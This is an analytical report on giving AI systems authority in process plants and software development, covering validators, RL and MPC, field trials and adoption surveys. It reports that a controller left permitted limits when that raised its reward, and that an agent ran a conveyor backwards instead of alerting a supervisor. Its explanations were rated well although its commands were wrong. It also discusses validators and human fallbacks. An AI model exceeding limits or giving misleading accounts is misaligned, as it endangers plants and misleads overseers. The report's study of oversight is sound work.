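Before anything reaches the reactor, a validator tests the proposal. It copies the present state into the twin, switches on the same fault and runs the proposal forward. Fixed rules then check whether the temperature recovers in time, whether any interlock would trip, and whether the valves can move as fast as the plan requires. In the tutorial's notation, the agent's action a goes ahead only if

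V(x, a, K, M) = accept

where x is the state of the plant, K the knowledge graph and M the model used for the check. M can be as simple as a list of permitted moves, in which case the check costs almost nothing but would pass a temperature setpoint that the cooling cannot reach. Catching that error takes a simulation, which is slower and leaves time for fewer attempts.

If the validator rejects the proposal, the reasons go into the next prompt. Vyas and colleagues advise naming the limit, the size of the breach and the actuator involved, because a bare refusal gives the model little information for correcting the proposal. They also suggest stopping when the same type of failure keeps recurring, rather than relying only on a maximum number of attempts.

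An accepted proposal goes to the PID loops as new setpoints, and the reactor settles at a lower rate of production. In the reactor experiment, the agent could try again up to five times before a fixed fallback policy took over. The 2025 framework also allows a handover to a human operator, but none of these experiments included one.

### What the model adds and what the validator adds

Vyas, Gill and colleagues tested each of two inexpensive OpenAI models ten times on every fault. The table gives the number of successful runs out of ten.

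| Simulated fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit: failed pump | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing unit: degraded pump | 10 | 5 |
| Mixing unit: clogged line | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing unit: sensor fault | 10 | 6 |
| Mixing unit: leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: fouled cooling | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor: degraded pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 | 4 |

Reactor runs that ended in the fallback counted as failures even if the plant kept operating. GPT-4.1-mini's runs averaged 33 seconds on the mixing unit and 52 seconds on the reactor, while the other model's averaged 41 and 43 seconds. Both models also completed ten fault-free runs on each process. The experiments did not test a conventional fault-tolerant controller on the same faults, so they don't show whether using an LLM is worthwhile.

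On the mixing unit, GPT-4o-mini never left out a pump or valve that the recovery needed, but it added unneeded ones. When the main pump was degraded, it kept switching on both that pump and the bypass, and 71 of its 184 activations were wrong. When a sensor was faulty, it chose the bypass although the normal route still worked.

The recovery rates reported for the mixing unit imply that GPT-4o-mini needed at least one correction in about 45 of its 60 runs, including the fault-free ones, and that retrying rescued about 36 of those 45. Without retries, it would have succeeded in roughly 15 runs instead of 51. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 and needed no corrections on these particular faults, so retrying with a good validator made up most of the difference between the models.

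Retrying works only if the model can use the feedback. With the reactor's cooling valve stuck, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in every run, after about two retries on average. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on the first attempt in four runs and failed the other six despite retrying. In those six runs, the validator still kept unsuitable setpoints from reaching the reactor, a benefit that a score counting only recoveries leaves out.

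*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) provides a more direct test by varying only the validator. It simulates a reactor that turns isopropanol into acetone, followed by a distillation column. The plant has eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 safety interlocks that the agents cannot override. The researchers tested four models on 20 scenarios with one or more faults, using five arrangements: no validation, a second LLM as judge, a digital twin, fixed checks on whether an action is permissible, and those checks combined with a prediction of the action's consequences.

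Without an agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. With the small Llama 3.2 model acting without validation, 13 did. Adding fixed checks reduced the number to 7, while using an LLM as judge instead raised it to 15. The difference between 13 and 15 may be random, but the difference between 15 and 7 is hard to attribute to chance. The larger difference also fits the argument that a second language model is a weak check on the first. A judge can do harm by approving a bad action or by blocking a good one until the plant trips.

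With validation, the other three models (GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B) had between 5 and 8 stops. At the researchers' assumed prices, they recovered $209,000 to $265,000 of a $399,000 loss. The best of these results leaves little room for improvement, because in four scenarios the condenser loses most of its cooling, and a separate analysis found no single permitted action that would have saved the plant. A more capable model would help there only if it had more time, a workable sequence of actions or different equipment.

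In the Stuttgart doctoral thesis *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, Xia (2026) tested agents on a modular production line in a laboratory. The agents planned sequences for 50 tasks given in ordinary language, and the line carried out 88% of the tasks successfully. In a separate test of 100 situations, each model had to read a series of events and issue the right command. GPT-4o got all the routine cases right but only 41% of the exceptions, such as missing parts and failed sensors. In one case, a conveyor would not move forward and the model should have alerted a supervisor, but it ran the conveyor backwards to clear a possible jam.

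After further training on examples from the line, GPT-4o got every case right, including the exceptions. Xia says this requires training data that represent the situations the system will meet. Exceptions are much easier to handle when someone has already collected examples of them than when nobody foresaw them. Training also did not help every model, and Mixtral's score on exceptions fell from 19% to 9%.

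The thesis offers evidence against relying on an agent's explanations to check its work. On exceptions, human raters gave untrained GPT-4o's explanations for its commands an average of 4.0 out of 5, although most of the commands were wrong.

### Reinforcement learning against model predictive control

RL controllers depend on simulation even more than LLM agents do, because they usually learn there too, and what they learn depends on the reward. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a controller that reads two temperatures in a simulated CSTR and sets one valve. Its reward at time t in a run of length T is

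r = −[u² + 10⁶ · (C − C_ref)²] · (e^(5t/T) − 1)/(e⁵ − 1)

Here u is the valve opening, from 0 to 1, C is the reactant concentration, and C_ref is its target. The large weight means that a concentration error of 0.001 is penalized as much as holding the valve fully open. The last factor grows from 0 at the start to 1 at the end and is only about 0.08 halfway through, so errors early in the run are barely penalized. That makes sense if the aim is a good steady state, but early errors can also damage a plant.

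The valve cannot go beyond fully open, so that limit needs no term in the reward. Nothing in the formula stops the reactor from overheating, however. The simplest way to add such a limit is a penalty:

reward = −(temperature error)² − μ · (pressure above the limit)²

Suppose μ is 100 and the controller can improve the first term by 2 if it lets the pressure go 0.1 bar over the limit. The penalty is 100 × 0.1² = 1, so breaking the limit gives a net improvement of 1. A larger μ makes violations rarer, but the controller can still trade the limit against other goals. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes hard constraints as a major unsolved challenge for process control.

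MPC can use the same objective but enforce the limit separately, by allowing only moves whose predicted pressure stays below it. *Computationally efficient Gauss-Newton reinforcement learning for model predictive control* (2025) does this on a CSTR with a target temperature of 126 °C. Its MPC minimizes the negative of the RL reward, predicts 20 steps ahead and treats the limits as constraints. As with a safety filter, the plant can still exceed a limit if the prediction is wrong.

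*MPCritic* (2025) compares a deep neural network controller trained by RL with an MPC that improves itself using the same learning algorithm. The test system was unstable and was not a chemical process. After 500,000 training steps in each of ten runs with random starting points, the MPC generally earned more reward and its results varied much less. The MPC matched the neural network's final average after fewer than 1,000 updates.

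The network also left the permitted region when doing so raised its reward. This is weaker evidence against RL than the difference in learning speed, because the network's reward included no penalty for leaving, while the MPC had the limit built in. The MPC could already plan ahead, whereas the network had to discover good behaviour by trial. RL might do better where a usable model is hard to write or too slow to optimise, but this experiment does not test such a case.

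The two methods can also be combined. *GP–RL–MPC* (2026) adds a learned estimate of long-term value to an MPC and tests it on a simulated CSTR. Every controller faces the same sequence of disturbances, which allows a fair comparison that would be impossible in a working plant. The controllers are also given the full state of the reactor, without added measurement noise, and the future setpoints. Plant operators may have less information and have to infer a quantity such as butanol content from temperature readings.

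### From the simulator to the plant

Simulation is most useful for studying rare faults. *OperAItor* can repeatedly simulate a loss of cooling in the column under identical conditions and compare five validators on the same emergency. A real refinery might go years without such an event, and would not let an experimental agent handle it.

GPT-4.1-mini completed 60 runs on the mixing unit without a failure, but by the 3/n rule its true failure rate could still be as high as 5%. Ten runs of the same fault mainly show how consistently a model responds to that fault, and are weak evidence of how it would handle a different one. Vyas and colleagues also acknowledge that the twin can only check actions against faults that someone has modelled beforehand.

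A more awkward weakness of a simulation-based validator is that it can accept a bad action when its model is wrong. In *OperAItor*, the validating twin matches the simulated plant exactly, so its predictions are correct, but a real twin would be somewhat wrong. Suppose the fouled jacket can remove 60% of the normal heat in the twin but only 50% in the plant, and heat production is proportional to feed. If the agent proposes cutting the feed to 55% of normal, the validator accepts and the reactor keeps heating up. If the agent proposes 55% again, the validator accepts again, because the error is in M and the retry loop does not check M.

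One remedy is to test each proposal over a range of conditions, for example with the jacket at 45% to 60%, and accept only actions that work across the whole range. The agent would then have to cut the feed to 45% when 50% would have been enough, which would reduce production. Choosing the width of the range requires measurements from the plant.

Some of these simulations include sensor faults and worn equipment, but in simplified form. The mixing unit has a faulty sensor and a degraded pump, and the monitoring program identifies both problems for the agent. *OperAItor* includes a pressure transmitter that reads 1.2 bar too low, but its interlocks use the true pressure, so it cannot reproduce the accident in which a single stuck transmitter causes both the controller and the trip to fail. Real equipment also tends to deteriorate in several places at once, and nobody identifies the faults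 in advance.

Simulation experiments often leave out time pressure too. *OperAItor* pauses the simulated plant while the agent decides, so its results measure the quality of the agent's decisions but not whether they would come soon enough. GPT-4.1-mini averaged 52 seconds on the reactor, which would take up almost half of the two minutes available on column C-1. Most of the models tested are small or old by 2026 standards. Newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes, but they would not necessarily answer faster, and the twin would still contain the same errors.

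The heater experiment gives a rough measure of the gap between simulation and hardware because it tested the same controllers in a digital twin and on real heaters. The PID controller's error was 3.6 times as large on the real heaters as in the twin, and GPT-3.5's was 1.7 times as large. Some of the increase came from changes in room conditions and starting temperatures, which the researchers had trouble keeping constant. The twin gave the correct ranking of the two controllers but a poor estimate of how well either would perform, even for a system as simple as two heaters on a bench.

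## Trials in working plants

### Google's data centres

Google tried AI on working equipment earlier than most companies, starting with the cooling of its data centres. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind trained neural networks on temperatures, pressures, power and pump speeds recorded by thousands of sensors in the data centres. One set of networks predicted energy use, and two more sets predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could reject settings likely to break an operating limit. The system recommended settings, and the data centre's managers decided whether to apply them.

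Evans and Gao tested the system on a live data centre by turning its recommendations on and off. Their graph of a typical test day shows energy use falling sharply when the recommendations start and jumping back when they stop. They report 40% less energy for cooling, which amounts to a 15% cut in overhead, the energy used by everything in the data centre except its computers. If overhead is 12 units for every 100 the computers use, a 15% cut saves 1.8 units out of 112, or 1.6% of the electricity bill.

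The operators told Google that carrying out the system's recommendations took too much effort, and asked whether it could achieve similar savings on its own. By 2018 the system was directly controlling the cooling in several data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cloud-based AI that reads the sensors every five minutes and picks the actions with the lowest predicted energy use. It drops any action in which it has low confidence and checks the rest against limits set by the operators. The local control system then checks the chosen action against its own limits. If the AI breaks a limit, control passes smoothly back to the ordinary rules.

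Operators supervised the algorithm that managed cooling in Google's data centers and could switch it off at any time, although MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) described it as managing the cooling "all by itself". Google also confined the algorithm to a narrower operating range than it might have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result.

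Gamble and Gao report that the energy saving grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. They compared energy use per ton of cooling (a ton is about 3.5 kW of heat removed) with the data centres' performance before AI control. This measure adjusts for busier servers but not for weather, and a ton of cooling takes less energy on a cold day. Their graph shows a trailing twelve-month average, which would even out the seasons once it covered a full year of direct AI control. The AI had been in direct control for only nine months, so part of the rise may reflect which months had entered the average. One operator singled out the way the AI used winter conditions to make colder water, which suggests that the season mattered.

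### Two buildings on alternating days

A later trial accounted for the weather much better. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) worked with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems, to test an RL controller called BCOOLER at two sites. One was a plant that cools several buildings on a university campus, and the other was a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

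Both sites cool their air with chilled water. Large refrigeration machines called chillers remove heat from the water, and cooling towers release that heat outdoors by evaporation. Every five minutes, BCOOLER chose 12 settings, including each chiller's water temperature, the flow through the pumps, and how many towers and pumps to run. The equipment's own controllers then worked towards those targets, so BCOOLER was at the third step of authority, where an AI system writes setpoints without approval.

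Most of the possible savings come from trade-offs between machines. Running the cooling towers harder uses more fan power but sends colder water to the chillers, which then use less power. The old rules kept the water temperature at a fixed setpoint. BCOOLER varied the setpoint with the conditions and set it lower on average.

The controller had to respect 59 limits on its own actions and 24 on later measurements. It could guarantee the first set, since it knows what it is about to send. The other 24 depend on how the building responds, so BCOOLER had to predict whether an action would break them. It listed up to 100,000 permitted actions and ran each through ten neural networks that looked 15 minutes ahead. The networks had the same design but different random starting points, so their disagreement gave a rough measure of uncertainty. An action survived only if

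predicted value + spread of the ten predictions ≤ limit

If the water may not exceed 45 °F (about 7 °C), an action with a predicted temperature of 44.2 °F passes when the spread of the networks' predictions is 0.5 °F, but not when it is 1.0 °F. From the actions that passed, BCOOLER normally chose the one with the lowest sum of predicted energy use and its spread. About 5% of the time, it instead tried a promising action on which the networks disagreed, to learn from the result. A full day under AI control would include about 14 of these small experiments in an occupied building. Because the ten networks were trained on the same data, their predictions can agree and still all be wrong.

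The site's existing rule-based controller ran the plant by default and served as the fallback. Trane's operator had to flip a switch before the building would accept BCOOLER's settings. Control returned to the old controller automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action. Either company could also switch BCOOLER off by hand, and only a person could turn it back on. The lack of any permitted action was a real problem because the building managers had never before had to write their limits as inequalities, and some limits contradicted each other. The researchers sometimes found the old controller taking actions that BCOOLER's limits ruled out, and worked with Trane to relax those limits.

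The researchers wrote rules to decide how many chillers to run, rather than using the neural networks. A chiller may start and stop at most once every two hours, so this decision requires looking much further ahead than 15 minutes.

The researchers also found that a plant's historical data can be poor training data. The old controller nearly always did the same thing in the same conditions, so the networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load and ignored the controller's actions. Their predictions looked accurate but were useless for choosing a setting. The researchers picked the inputs by hand and trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much.

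To measure the savings, Luo and colleagues let the two controllers run the plant on alternate days for three months at each site. They discarded the first two hours after every handover, when the plant still showed the effects of the previous controller. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the controllers only within each group. BCOOLER used 9% less energy than the old controller at the university and 13% less at the other site. It kept measurements within their limits most of the time, about as reliably as the old controller.

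The baseline was also fairly strong, because engineers had retuned the old controller while preparing the sites for AI. Luo and colleagues therefore infer that the saving would be larger relative to an average plant. It is less certain that the saving would hold all year, because both trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, and BCOOLER saved more in cool weather and at low load. In hot weather the machines run close to full capacity, which leaves little to optimise, so a site with long summers might save less than 9%.

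The trials prove much less about safety. BCOOLER retrained every day, and its developers fixed software during the test, so no single version built up a long record. Some of what it learned was also risky. A sensor inside one chiller read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, so BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F to get the permitted 45 °F. If a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water 2 °F too warm until the controller detected the change.

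*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still classes this work as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. One reason may be the custom engineering involved, since Luo and colleagues say that large-scale use would require much less of it per building. The survey also does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed RL, because it may have been predictive control, though Luo and colleagues call their core algorithm similar to the data-centre one. Whether the systems count as RL matters little for safety, since both use trained networks to predict the results of many possible actions and depend on those predictions being right.

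### How cooler weather can look like a saving

Most companies that report savings from AI compare the plant's performance before and after installation. Changes in the weather can make this comparison misleading. Suppose a cooling plant needs 0.60 kW per ton of cooling in warm hours and 0.45 kW in cool ones, and an AI system replaces the old controller at the end of summer. The plant will use less power per ton in autumn even if the AI makes no difference.

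| Period | Warm hours | Cool hours | Average kW per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, old controller | 80% at 0.60 | 20% at 0.45 | 0.570 |
| After, AI controller | 30% at 0.60 | 70% at 0.45 | 0.495 |

Energy per ton has fallen by 13%, as much as BCOOLER saved at its better site, entirely because of the weather. If the AI also saved 5% in both kinds of hour, the comparison would show a 17.5% drop. If the AI had taken over in spring instead, with the two mixes of weather reversed, the same 5% saving would appear as a 9% increase in energy use.

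Changes in the feed can distort results in the same way. In the Siemens column, the steam must boil all the isopropanol that leaves at the top, plus the reflux. If the ratio of reflux to product stays constant, the steam needed per tonne of feed is roughly proportional to the share of isopropanol in the feed. If that share drops from 50% to 45%, steam use drops by about 10%, regardless of who or what controls the valves. No sensor there records the share, so nobody could correct for the change afterwards.

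Preparing a plant for a trial can also produce savings. Engineers typically repair sensors, clean equipment and retune loops before they hand control to an AI system. Suppose this work saves 5% and the AI then saves 9% of what remains. In a before-and-after comparison, the AI would get credit for the full 13.6%. Luo and colleagues avoided this error because both of their controllers ran on the retuned plant.

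Alternating the controllers each day removes most of these errors. Over three months, each controller runs for about 45 days, in the same weeks and with the equipment in the same state. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller also runs equally often on each day of the week. In the example, about 55% of the hours might be warm for both controllers, so an AI with no real effect would show a saving of about zero. Sorting the hours by temperature and load corrects the remaining imbalance, at least for measured conditions.

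Alternating between two controllers is a better test in a chiller plant than in a refinery. A distillation column can take hours to settle after a change, and one tank of feed may last for days. If the owner switched controllers weekly instead of daily, three months would yield 13 periods to compare instead of 90, and one unusual delivery of feed could decide the result. If one controller caused fouling, the fouling would also affect the plant's performance under the other.

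Handbacks can bias even a trial that alternates between an AI system and the old controller. If the AI returns control in the hardest hours, and an analyst counts those hours under the old controller, the AI will look better than it is. It is fairer to count every hour under the controller scheduled to run it.

### Yokogawa's column and gas plant

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, has taken RL further into heavy industry than Google did. It developed its method, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018. Dynamic policy programming changes the control rule gradually, by penalising each new version for departing far from the last. The kernel part estimates the value of a new situation from similar ones the program has already encountered. The factorial part breaks a joint decision about many valves into smaller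 decisions. Five valves with ten positions each have 100,000 combinations but only 50 individual settings, so splitting the decision means the program needs far fewer trials.

An FKDPP controller learns in a simulator, which is itself a model. Once trained, the controller does not consult an explicit model, unlike MPC. The trade magazine Engineer Live, in *AI agency*, describes FKDPP as working "without predefined models", which is true only of the trained controller.

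The first long trial took place on a distillation column at a JSR chemical plant in Japan. The column separates two substances with similar boiling points, and weather easily upsets it. According to Yokogawa (2022), neither PID control nor more advanced methods had managed to automate this part of the column, so experienced operators set the valves by hand. The AI took over those valves. It had to hold the liquid levels and keep the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible from elsewhere in the plant.

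The two companies spent most of the 18-month project preparing. They built a simulator from the plant's design data and trained the controller in it. They then ran the controller on past data to see what it would have done when problems occurred, and on live data while veteran operators judged its instructions. They let it operate the valves only after these tests. The plant's interlocks stayed in force, and staff had a plan in case the AI malfunctioned.

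The controller ran the column for 35 consecutive days (840 hours) in January and February 2022. Yokogawa reports that all the product met the standard for shipment and that "basically, no human intervention was required". By the 3/n rule, 840 hours without a failure are compatible with a true rate of one failure every 12 days. The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and lasted almost a year in all, which lengthens that interval to about four months. The longer run is also better evidence because outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C and the same model kept working after engineers modified the plant.

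In March 2023 the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the system. Yokogawa (2023) called this the world's first formal adoption of RL for direct control of a plant, based on a search of public sources by the research firm IoT Analytics. Yokogawa also reported 40% lower steam use and CO2 emissions than under manual control, but according to a footnote, the comparison is only with the steam that operators had used to maintain the liquid level.

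The 40% figure comes from a before-and-after comparison with hand-set valves, which are an easy baseline to beat because an operator cannot readjust a valve every few minutes all night and would sensibly leave a margin of extra steam. Neither announcement reports a trial of a modern MPC on the same valves, so it is unclear how much of the saving comes from RL and how much from automation itself. A column that already has good automatic control is unlikely to save 40%. Opportunities to replace manual control may be common, though. In *AI Enables Industrial Autonomous Operations*, a conference talk for Yokogawa's American arm, Van der Bijl cites expert estimates that up to 30% of process control loops run in manual mode.

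The method still starts from each plant's own records. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) describes developing an FKDPP model, starting with two years of process history.

Yokogawa's largest announced deployment is at Fadhili, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia owned by the oil company Aramco. Several coordinated FKDPP agents control the unit that removes acid gases (hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide) from natural gas. The unit absorbs these gases in a liquid called amine, then uses steam to drive them out so that the amine can be reused. Yokogawa (2025) says it trained the agents in a simulator, introduced them section by section in three phases, and connected them to its own DCS so that the plant's existing safety functions still applied.

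The company reports using 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, with a steadier process and far fewer manual interventions. It calls these results initial and says a detailed evaluation is still under way. It does not give the baseline, the length of the comparison or the limits on what the agents may change. The savings in amine, steam and power may reflect a single improvement, because a unit that circulates less amine needs less steam to clean it and less power to pump it.

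A change in the feed gas could explain the savings, because gas with 10% less acid gas needs roughly 10% less amine to clean it under any controller. Yokogawa says the savings came "despite ambient condition changes", which addresses the weather but not the feed. Engineer Live repeats the percentages but adds no measurements. The figures are plausible and close to what BCOOLER achieved in a better-designed test, but they remain a vendor's early estimate until Yokogawa or Aramco publishes the evaluation.

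### Alarm forecasts and the trial at Ruwais

Honeywell, another large supplier of control systems, started with a tool that advises operators. Its Experion Operations Assistant combines a plant's history with live readings to warn operators of alarms before they happen, but leaves the response to them. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) reports that the company released it in April 2026 after pilots with Chevron and TotalEnergies, in which the warnings came an average of 5–10 minutes before the alarm.

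A few more minutes of warning can matter a great deal. On the refinery column C-1, five more would give operators seven minutes instead of two before the relief valves open. Forecasts help most with problems that build up slowly. On C-1, a forecast could hardly add much more than five minutes, because the alarm already sounds about seven minutes after the cooling water fails, and readings taken before the failure may show no sign of it.

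The average warning time also leaves out false alarms. Suppose a unit has one real incident a week and the assistant catches nine in ten of them. If it makes a forecast every five minutes and raises a false warning 1% of the time, operators get about 20 false warnings for each real one and would soon stop looking at them. The pilots show that the assistant can warn operators early, but Honeywell's published figures include neither a false-warning rate nor a count of incidents avoided, so it is unclear whether the warnings are useful.

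Honeywell gave an AI agent authority to act at a petrochemical site run by Borouge in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. Writing for Honeywell in *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, Ford (2026) says the agent "autonomously identified and corrected abnormal situations with minimal operator oversight". He describes this as closed-loop operation and the furthest Honeywell has gone. It corresponds to the fourth step of authority, handling abnormal situations.

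Ford doesn't say how many situations the agent handled, what it could adjust or how often it made mistakes. His description would fit an agent that brought a drifting temperature back into range three times or one that saved the unit from a shutdown. The trial does show that a large operator was willing to let an AI agent correct problems in live production, which few companies have publicly said they are willing to do.

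In January 2026 Borouge announced that it had completed the proof of concept. *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) reports that the results "indicate the potential" to raise efficiency by up to 20%, cut downtime by 20% and lower operating costs by up to 15%. These percentages are not measurements. A short trial could hardly have measured the cut in downtime, because a unit that averages ten stops a year will have eight or fewer in about one year out of three by chance alone.

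Honeywell has since turned the work into a product, Experion Cognition, which makes recommendations and automated decisions. In June 2026, Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition for Borouge International* reported that it would go on sale in the third quarter of the year. That quarter has ended, but it is unconfirmed whether the product was released on time. Ford, writing in late August, still called the Ruwais work a pilot and did not mention a release. Hydrocarbon Engineering also reports that Experion Cognition gave 5–10 minutes' warning in pilots. Since the new product includes the Operations Assistant, this is probably the earlier result reported again.

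### Ambitious plans with people in charge

Other well-known projects use AI heavily but leave the decisions to people. Siemens and the chipmaker Nvidia are developing tools for an AI-run factory at a working electronics plant in Erlangen, Germany. *Окончательное решение остается за человеком*, a column by Леви in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes two of these tools. The first prepares for the inspection of circuit boards before they are made. An AI system generates thousands of realistic images from the digital design, some with defects, and a second system learns from these to spot faults on real boards. The other tool is an AI planner that suggests ways to fit a new order into production. Staff test the options on a digital copy of the factory, and a person makes the final decision.

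Siemens claims that the image method cuts engineering work by up to 85% and the time to bring a product to market by up to 40%. The second figure covers only the preparation of new products, not the speed of the factory. Neither tool changes the plant by itself, so neither is a digital operator. Someone would have a chance to catch a planning error before it wasted time and materials.

Aker BP, which operates the Yggdrasil oil and gas fields off Norway, wants to start three platforms there with one button. In POWER, a vice president of Siemens Energy, which supplies the control systems, calls the one-button start an ambition. Production should begin in 2027, and two of the platforms will normally have nobody on board. The AI will at first give recommendations to staff on shore. Remote operation is separate from AI control, since people on shore can do all the work of controlling an unmanned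 platform, but announcements often conflate the two.

### How common such authority is

Nobody appears to publish a count of plants where AI acts without approval. The available numbers come from surveys, mostly paid for by companies that sell industrial software or advice, and the questions rarely cover what a plant engineer would want to know.

Deloitte's *AI in Manufacturing*, a 2026 survey of more than 140 manufacturers, found that 84% already get measurable value from AI but that only 20% of their uses have grown beyond a limited scale. Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report*, which draws on 1,000 operational leaders in 19 countries, describes 2025 as a year of experiments and predicts that many companies will move to production in 2026. Both are consistent with the trials above, where pilots greatly outnumber lasting installations, but they cover the use of AI, not how much authority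 it has. Past expectations have been too optimistic. In a 2021 Yokogawa survey of 534 decision makers, 42% expected AI for optimising plants to have a significant impact on autonomy within three years, a period that ended before Yokogawa announced Fadhili.

A 2025 survey by the Swedish software company IFS asked more directly about trust, and 29% of the 1,700 senior decision makers surveyed trusted AI to make strategic decisions. Blackman (2025), in *The ‘invisible revolution’*, concludes from this that industry does not really want AI near critical operations. The figure doesn't establish this, because a manager might refuse to let AI decide whether to close a factory and still let it adjust a steam valve. IFS's *Industrial workforce capacity gap being filled by agentic digital workers* (August 2026) presented research by the analysts Futurum Group, in which 5.7% of decision makers trusted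 AI to act fully autonomously and 10% of companies ran mostly autonomous AI.

In October 2026, IFS published results from a survey of more than 2,200 professionals at large industrial companies, which the polling firm Censuswide conducted between 17 August and 3 September. According to OKdiario's *La IA industrial de IFS deja preguntar a la fábrica qué pasa*, 43% of front-line respondents had brought in digital workers during the previous year, and only 4% of organisations required human approval for decisions supported by AI. Together, these figures suggest that industrial companies are using AI with little human oversight.

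That reading is probably wrong. "Digital worker" is IFS's term for an AI agent that carries out operational tasks, and its customer examples mostly involve purchase orders and similar paperwork. The published figures don't separate agents that write setpoints from agents that file orders. The 4% is also hard to reconcile with IFS's own platform, where 40% of agent transactions include human review. Perhaps few companies require approval for every decision, but many require it for some. Exame's *O calcanhar de aquiles da IA na indústria* (2026) adds to the confusion by placing the 5.7% from Futurum beside the Censuswide results without indicating that it comes from a different study.

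The same survey found that 11% of companies had validated AI results in processes critical to safety or quality, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. The survey figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the companies use AI in such processes. It would represent most of those users if 15% of companies use AI this way, but only a small minority if 80% do. IFS has a commercial interest in the more alarming interpretation because it launched a product with built-in limits, approvals and audit records on the day it released the survey.

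## AI that writes and maintains software

AI agents have far more freedom in software companies than in refineries because developers can usually undo a bad change quickly, and a computer can check much of an agent's work by running the code. People sometimes call what the agents produce "self-written software", although most of it still starts with a person's request. The agent receives a goal, reads the existing code, edits it, runs the tests, fixes whatever fails, and submits or releases the change.

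### From request to release

Sentry's *We have a Slopware Factory* describes one small job. An employee of the software company asked Junior, its in-house agent, to delete an experimental task board, without saying where the code was. Junior found it by searching past conversations, removed it and opened a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before it is merged into the shared code. The employee glanced at the change, clicked Approve and switched on automatic merging. Automated tests ran, with Junior left to deal with any failures, and the change merged a few minutes later. The job cost $1.32 and took five minutes of the employee's time.

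The employee admits to having "barely looked at the code", but the click satisfied Sentry's review requirement. A company can therefore truthfully say that AI wrote its code and engineers approved it, even if no one read parts of that code. Releasing code without any human review goes further, and the share of code that AI writes does not show how often companies do this.

Junior fell just short of being a digital operator, because a person did approve the change but hardly checked it.

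### What the percentages count

Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *Cloud Next '26* that AI writes 75% of the company's new code. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025. Pichai added that all of the code is "approved by engineers" (quoted in Keegan, *75%*), but approval can mean anything from an hour's study to a click like the one at Sentry.

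Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to its *When AI builds itself*. In January, a spokesperson had given Fortune (2026) a range of 70% to 90%. AI companies are probably not typical. Fortune also cites a study in *Science* that estimated AI's share of Python functions on the code-hosting site GitHub at about 29% in the United States, and lower elsewhere.

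AI can write a high share of a company's code without people writing less. If the company's code output grows fivefold and its people write as much as before, AI's share is 80%. The share also depends on whether it is measured in pull requests or lines. At a company discussed below, the median AI-written pull request changed 66 lines, compared with 41 for the others. If those were averages and AI wrote half of the pull requests, it would have written 62% of the lines.

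None of these percentages measures quality. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Its evidence on quality is weaker than its evidence on quantity. Many staff, but not all, believe that Claude's code is now about as good as human code. Claude succeeded in 76% of the most open-ended coding sessions in May, but success was judged by another Claude, which could easily have missed defects that nobody noticed during the session.

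Anthropic also has an automated reviewer read proposed code changes before they are merged. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's claude.ai service. Human engineers had let those bugs through, so the reviewer is a useful but incomplete safeguard.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses far better data than a company announcement usually provides. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its developers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year.

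Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that developer started using AI, relative to coworkers whose use did not change in the same months. They estimated that AI use at the April 2026 level multiplied output by about 1.46.

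The size of that gain is uncertain. The developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and more productive developers may use them more. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level, although both methods tend to understate an effect that grows over time. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. In code repositories created before 2022, the gain was about 12% and could have been due to chance. Most large industrial firms have a lot of old code, so they will probably gain less than this company did.

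The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers apparently did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The study does not measure whether the additional code was worth having.

Reviewers could not keep up. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

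| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
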